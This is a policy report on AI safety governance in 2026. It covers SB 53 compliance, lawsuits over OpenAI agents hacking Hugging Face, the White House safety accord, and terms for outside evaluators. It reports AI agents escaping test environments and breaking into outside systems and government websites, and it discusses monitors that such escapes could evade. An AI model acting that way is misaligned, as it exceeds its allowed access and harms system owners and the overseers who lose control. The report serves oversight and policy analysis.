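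OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its work on severe risks, and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. That defence may work for hacking and weapons, where the two frameworks overlap. OpenAI could also say that it had assigned the tiers without publishing them.

It is much weaker for loss of control. If OpenAI did not assess that risk, it departed from its framework, and if it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the time it deployed the model. Unless such a summary exists outside the documents Forlini describes, the Midas Project seems to be right on this point. But the Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the fines.

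The case does show the value of specific promises in a framework. Anyone could look for twelve tiers (four for each of three releases) and find them missing. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" the four risks, outsiders would have had very little to check.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

OpenAI faces two lawsuits in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, and the main claims in both rest on laws older than SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a class action, but LASST appears to be suing only on its own behalf. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, LASST wants no damages. It asks the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's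 computers without permission.

LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says it qualifies because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

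Knowledge is probably harder for LASST to prove. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that staff caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. LASST points out that the company had switched off cyber safeguards and set its agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

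California's AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted on its own. LASST must still prove the rest of its case. OpenAI called the hack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the second suit on behalf of the state on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's safety) and of misleading people about its tests. He had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

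According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The company also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and would not describe every incident it knew about. If the court agrees, that would be a poor sign for laws that rely on companies to report on themselves.

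The allegation about internal policies closely resembles the conduct that SB 53 punishes, but the older laws may be more useful to the state in this case. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million but not for orders to change how a company tests its models. It would take 400 violations at $2,500 each to reach $1 million, though a court might count a misleading statement to many customers as many violations.

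OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces. Agents from other companies have broken into outside systems, so the state may have to explain why it sued only OpenAI. But the reply does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could pre-empt all these laws, either by replacing them with a single federal law or by cancelling them and putting nothing in their place. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, some states could also lose federal money for broadband. An executive order cannot repeal a state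 law, so the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Levi and colleagues likewise describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine argues instead that the three laws are similar enough to have created a de facto national standard, which seems closer to the truth on frontier safety. A company can satisfy most of the requirements in all three states with one framework, one transparency report per model and a 72-hour deadline for incidents. The main additional requirement is an annual audit, and a developer can hire one auditor for the whole company. The patchwork argument would be stronger if other states set conflicting thresholds or required different tests.

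By the end of September 2026, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom had defended SB 53 as especially important "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". If the federal government adopts rules for reporting critical incidents that are at least as strict as SB 53's, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow those instead.

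## The White House accord of September 2026

In September 2026, with Congress deadlocked, the White House obtained another set of voluntary promises. That summer, models under test had repeatedly got into real computer systems outside the test. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further disclosures in September from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models had reached American and Australian government websites. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and on 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable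 models. President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, signed a safety accord with the leaders of six companies on 29 September.

### Four layers of controls

The accord has two names. The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but it is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised to:

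1. set up robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended
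4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. No developer from outside the United States signed.

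Promising an outside auditor is a bigger step for some signatories than for others. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, which requires outside evaluations in most cases, and xAI had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in mid-September to give outside evaluators access from inside their companies.

The first promise, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that controls should "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most specific part of the accord, because the owner of a hacked system can usually tell that something went wrong. But the companies promised only to have controls with this aim, so after another hack, a company could argue that its controls were robust and that it was unlucky.

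The third promise is also narrow, because an auditor who assesses whether controls work "as intended" compares them with the company's own plans. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of all attempts by its models to leave a test environment. If the monitor catches half, the auditor would have to report that it works as intended, even though the other half succeed.

None of the four promises obliges a company to delay or withhold a model, whatever the auditor finds. The accord also contains no thresholds.

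Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no way of enforcing the commitments. A company that breaks a moral obligation may lose its reputation, but it does not face a fine or a lawsuit for that alone. Trump also told reporters that these models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. If he is right, the auditors he had just asked the companies to hire will find the models hard to examine.

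### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This became the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that is supposed to carry out the accord with the six companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

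Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave the organisation and keep building models.

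Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force started work in mid-October, with a charter and a 120-day deadline. If the 120 days began then, they end in mid-February 2027. The Force also told the companies to report incidents, which none of the accord's four promises had covered, and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

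The accord does not specify what the government would do to a company that kept quiet. California can fine a developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, but the Force has no comparable power under the accord. The government could still pressure a company in other ways, such as cancelling its contracts, but the company could not know the consequences of silence in advance, and officials could treat friendly companies more gently than unfriendly ones.

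### The dates agreed in December

For two months the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the Force met with all six companies and they agreed on some deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of monitoring how safe its models are | 31 December 2026 |
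| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for building technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for a meeting at which independent directors check whether it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The White House says each company "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Seoul ministers used a similar phrase about thresholds but did not produce any. Companies have little reason not to promise the meeting outright, since a board meeting is much easier to arrange than an international agreement on thresholds.

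The dates improve the accord's results on the five tests, but only on some of them.

| Test | As signed on 29 September | After 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Six named companies | The same six |
| To what act? | Broad duties, such as "empower" a team and "partner with" an auditor | Form a team, hire an auditor, announce a roadmap, adopt internal standards |
| By what date? | None | 31 December or 31 January for each first step, but none for finishing an audit |
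| Who checks, and with what evidence? | The company's own team, its auditor and its board committee | The same people, with no duty to publish what they find |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The biggest improvement is in the second and third tests. In October, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for the right partner, but from 1 January it will have missed a deadline. However, only the roadmap has to be public, since the companies agreed to "announce" it. A company could hire an auditor without naming the firm, and the public would have to rely on the company's or the White House's assurance that it had done so.

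A company could sign the accord and meet every deadline without the public or the government learning anything more about how safe its models are. On 30 December, it could call three of its engineers a monitoring team and sign an audit contract that sets no date for a report. It could post a one-page roadmap under which its technical controls will be ready at the end of 2028. In January, it could adopt a standard that requires somebody to look through its models' activity logs once a month. It could aim to hold the committee meeting but fail to find a date that suits the directors.

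A real company would probably do better than this, because journalists will compare its roadmap with five others. The Force can also ask awkward questions at its next meeting. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a date carries no penalty. The most useful next step would be a deadline for each auditor's first assessment, along with a promise to publish at least a summary. Evaluators have tried to set out in detail what else a sound audit requires.

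### The case for the accord

One advantage of the accord is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while the audits that Illinois requires do not start until 2028. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters at the White House that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive. The companies can revise a one-page accord much faster than Congress can amend a law, and they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve.

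In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies need to make models safer as well as more capable.

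The signatories mostly presented the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Huang said safety and innovation did not conflict. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei also called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The accord's text is closer to Amodei's view, since the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

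A joint promise also reduces the fear of falling behind. If all six companies pay for auditors and monitoring, none of them falls behind the other five as a result. The promise offers less reassurance about measures that slow development, because Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are not part of the accord.

Cooperation among competitors has legal risks too. In September, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The accord's promises are less risky, since hiring an auditor does not restrict what a company sells. But if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on a limit on training or releasing models, they could expect similar lawsuits, and the president's signature would not exempt them from antitrust law.

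### The case against it

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms was through robust legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. The accord provides none of these. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have worse consequences as models improve.

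Self-policing had also just failed at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that staff had warned OpenAI's executives that nobody was supervising model tests closely enough, and that the executives had overridden them to avoid delaying releases. The accord says companies must "empower" their monitoring teams, but it doesn't give these teams the right to stop a test or a release.

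The board committee addresses this problem better, at least on paper. Under the accord, the monitoring team reports to directors who do not run the company day to day and so have less reason to protect a launch date. But those directors still depend on whoever appoints them. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace a committee that blocked one of his decisions.

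Another objection is that the accord may change very little. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to. For example, if OpenAI names one of its embedded assessors as its auditor, it will meet the December deadline with an arrangement it had pledged before the accord. Changes at Meta, Nvidia and xAI would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

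The government's attitude makes strict enforcement unlikely. Earlier on the day he signed, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He also listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI but, as Duball noticed, left out the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it would be a natural choice to pursue a signatory that falsely claimed to have kept its promises.

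The accord cannot force a reluctant company to do anything, as its critics say, but it still has some value. An auditor who finds a serious fault creates a record, and directors who receive it will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. That record could be important evidence in a lawsuit like those over the Hugging Face hack. It could also tempt a company to ask its auditor to put as little as possible in writing.

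### The bills in Congress

Binding rules made no progress that day. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, sought unanimous consent on 29 September for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a procedure that allows a single senator to block a bill. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). No other senator had to take a position, so the objection is little evidence of how much support the bill had. Lau and colleagues count two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped from passing by unanimous consent in September.

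Senators from both parties had been negotiating a more ambitious law. Their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws.

That would have been a difficult bargain for supporters of the state laws. None of those laws lets a state block a model just because it is dangerous, so a federal agency with that power could do more than all three states together. But an administration that opposes guardrails might well not use the power, and if the agency never did, the country would have given up working rules on incident reports and audits for very little in return.

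By the day of the signing, these talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. Among other senators, John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a separate safety bill, but none of these proposals was scheduled for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

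## Terms for independent evaluators and auditors

By 31 December 2026, each of the accord's six signatories is supposed to have an outside auditor. The accord does not set the terms that determine how much these auditors can find out, such as which records they may see and whether anyone outside the company reads their reports. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Two groups published their own terms that autumn.

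### Three different jobs

People use "evaluator" and "auditor" loosely for three jobs. A tester, such as a government institute, runs evaluations on a model and reports what it can do. An auditor checks whether the company followed its safety framework and whether its public claims are true. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's, and can do some testing and some auditing while a model is still in training.

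Suppose company X has promised not to release a model that more than doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task. A tester runs the trial and finds that the rate rises from 5 to 9 percent, within the limit. An auditor confirms that X ran its own trial on time and that the right committee saw the result. Both could miss that X ran its trial three times, got 12 percent twice and filed only the third result. Someone working alongside the team would be more likely to notice.

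Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators build their work around the developer's own safety claims, trying to verify or refute them before reporting publicly. If a company claims to monitor everything its agents do internally, an evaluator can search the logs for activity the monitor missed. Evaluators would also need to point out missing claims, because a company is unlikely to volunteer one it can't support.

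The value of an audit also depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Stating the level would help readers interpret a clean result, since "no serious problems found" means little if the auditor spent three weeks with documents the company picked. An audit at the lowest level would probably satisfy the accord, and the companies have so far agreed to nothing close to the highest.

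### The Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations, founded and chaired by the nonprofit Transluce. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 200 people have signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League.

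The letter's first condition is independence. Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest. A company may still choose the evaluator and pay it a flat fee.

Companies should also embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. This makes it harder for a company to hire one friendly evaluator and treat its opinion as final.

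The third condition covers publication. Evaluators should be able to report their methods, their findings and the access they had, and speak to the board without going through management. The company may remove material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. This restricts the company much more than a normal confidentiality agreement would, but "intellectual property" could cover almost anything about how a company trains a model. The signatories set no maximum number of days for this process and do not name anyone to settle disputes about what to remove.

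Under the fourth condition, companies may not retaliate, including by suing, against evaluators who use reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should also have funding that continues after a bad report. Researchers have wanted legal protection for years. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* supported "safe harbors", typically company promises not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. A ban can be as effective as a lawsuit because evaluators need accounts that the company controls, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* points out.

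The last condition is that evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including to systems, data, offices and private conversations with staff. Apollo Research (2026) argues that access to a model's inner workings matters more as models learn to recognise tests. But the letter's standard is the access given to the company's own risk assessors, so a company that withholds information from its safety staff can also withhold it from evaluators.

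The letter sets no minimum time for an evaluation. Evaluators embedded throughout training may not need one, but testers who arrive shortly before launch do, and for them the EU code's suggested 20 working days is more useful.

The conditions also don't oblige a company to act on what evaluators find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the letter, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Without these, evaluation risks "ending up as a checkbox exercise". Her organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

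### Trust Needs Evidence

Researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, published *Trust Needs Evidence: Principles for Independent AI Evaluation* in October 2026. According to Pielemeier, its 141 signatories include company staff, government representatives, academics and civil society leaders. Like the Forum's letter, it responds to the industry's calls for outside scrutiny.

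The principles call for shared standards that make evaluations comparable across countries. At present, a British evaluator might report that a model completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, while an American evaluator reports 60 percent for the same model because they gave it better tools or more attempts. A company could then quote whichever result it preferred. Common standards would prevent some of this, though they would need frequent revision.

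The Forum's signatories likewise want their conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced". One of them, Vinh Nguyen, is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. He had made a similar case a few days earlier in the Council's *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026), which calls voluntary commitments a start but argues that real safety will take enforceable standards and independent oversight.

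### Who counts as independent

The Forum already had a standard for its own field, AEF-1, which it published with a checklist in December 2025. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it. But critics doubt that the Forum's members are independent enough.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the member organisations depend on the same charitable money, much of it connected with effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. The paper also objects that staff move between these organisations and the industry. Page Hedley, who runs one member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

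These ties don't show that any evaluation was wrong. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it in or near a frontier company, and a rule that excluded them all would leave very few evaluators. The criticisms of AEF-1 itself in Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, are more specific:

- its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers
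- evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns part of their organisation, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it
- donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies
- an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back

The first three are fairly easy to fix. For instance, the standard could forbid evaluators from taking a job at a company within a year of evaluating it. The fourth is harder because disclosure doesn't help. Everybody already knows that evaluators like METR and Apollo want access to the next model too, and as long as the company decides who gets it, they have a reason to be gentle.

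### What companies have granted

For years, companies gave outside evaluators limited access, information and time. OpenAI gave METR more access for its August 2025 report on GPT-5, letting it see the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. This requirement would breach the Forum's third condition unless the staff removed only the permitted kinds of material.

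AI companies offered outside evaluators more access in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access", and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do so. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators.

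On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI is retreating from that pledge but hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

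A company can reasonably start with a limited pilot, since an evaluator with an employee's access could leak or lose whatever an employee could. But OpenAI could easily have said which parts of Altman's promise it was postponing, and until when. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements will create meaningful oversight.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

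Embedded evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such conversations.

OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

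The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, but Korbak may still have shared information or used a channel that company policy didn't allow. OpenAI needs such policies because details of an unreleased model's weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. But neither the messages nor the investigation's findings are public, so outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was, or whether OpenAI would have punished it as severely if the information had gone to a friendly supplier.

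Whoever is right, the remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. The Forum's letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. California's SB 53 doesn't protect whistleblowers for reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. To remedy this, each agreement with an evaluator could list what staff may discuss and forbid the company to punish anyone who keeps to the list. METR and OpenAI signed their agreement five weeks after the dismissals, so the dispute did not end their cooperation.

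### Hassabis's standards body and FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 that the US lead in setting up a common body to test the industry's frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The body would update its tests every quarter. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, 30 days before general release, and the tests could become mandatory once they had been shown to work. A board of independent technical experts and open-source representatives would lead the work, and the private sector would supply most of the computing power and technical staff.

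Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. Rubio-Licht cites CNN reporting that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing it in September.

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. The firms FINRA oversees pay for it, and the industry does most of the work of regulating itself. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished.

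| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The firms it oversees | The AI companies |
| Who must take part | Most brokers, by federal law | Nobody at first, though it could become mandatory |
| What it examines | How firms and their staff behave | Mainly what models can do and how they behave |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | No US agency has comparable powers over AI developers |
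| What it can do | Fine, suspend or expel | Test models before release and coordinate a slowdown |

The proposal copies FINRA's funding model but, at least at first, would not legally require companies to accept the new body's decisions, as brokers must accept FINRA's. It also focuses on testing models, whereas FINRA's work is closer to auditing. A company whose executives ignored warnings about unsupervised tests could still submit a model that passed every benchmark.

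Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the proposed body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Neither a tester nor an auditor could do this alone. This power in particular would need a basis in law because a joint slowdown carries antitrust risk.

Elon Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies should test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and computing power to do this, and would be keen to find faults. But they would also learn each other's secrets, and two companies that test each other might both prefer to be lenient.

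### Who chooses the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is right about private evaluators but overlooks the government institutes. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar fund. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, partly to reduce the antitrust risk when competitors pool money. To qualify, assessors would need red-teaming experience and strong security of their own.

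A company that picks its own auditor can start quickly and choose someone it trusts with its secrets. But the auditor will want the contract renewed, which gives it a reason to soften criticism. If a public body assigns the auditor and pays the fee, the auditor can criticize the company without risking its income.

Experimental evidence from another industry supports assigning auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported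 more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

The result may not fully carry over to AI evaluation. An inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model is deceptive, so their work is harder to recheck. There are also few qualified evaluators to assign. A public body that assigns them has its own interests, too. If critics are right about White House influence on the American testing institute, an auditor the institute assigned might be independent of the company but not of the government.

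Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. The Illinois law will require them from 2028, and developers will hire their own auditors. As a compromise, the company could choose from a list of evaluators approved by a public body, much as it can under company X's pledge, but a common fund would pay the evaluator and the public body would decide whether it returns the following year. The company would keep some control over who sees its secrets, and the evaluator would no longer depend on the company for its next job.

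## The international declarations of 2026

Governments would be mainly responsible for setting up the public bodies and funds that could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Governments have made few firm promises about their own conduct since the summits began, and two from 2024 produced little.

### Two promises from 2024

The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 planned to have proposals for shared thresholds ready by the Paris summit nine months later, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contained any. The science was hard, and the politics had changed by the deadline. So each company still sets its own thresholds, and a model that crosses one company's threshold might not cross another's.

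The other promise came from Britain's Labour Party, whose 2024 election manifesto committed to binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won, but in that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. The government had not published one by the end of 2025.

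A British law would have applied directly to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It might also have annoyed the US government and the American companies whose goodwill UK AISI needs, and that risk probably made waiting attractive.

The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI could escape human control, and he wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). A government with a majority can pass a domestic law alone, but the G20 agreement would need the consent of the United States, China and India, none of which signed the call for control that other leaders published that September.

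### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

That call began with Norway and Finland. In mid-September, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained why he had been contacting other leaders about AI. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Five days later, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

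The signatories were leaders or ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. That makes 20 countries, the same number as in the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026). The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number as 21 and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as not having signed.

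The leaders had three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
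3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

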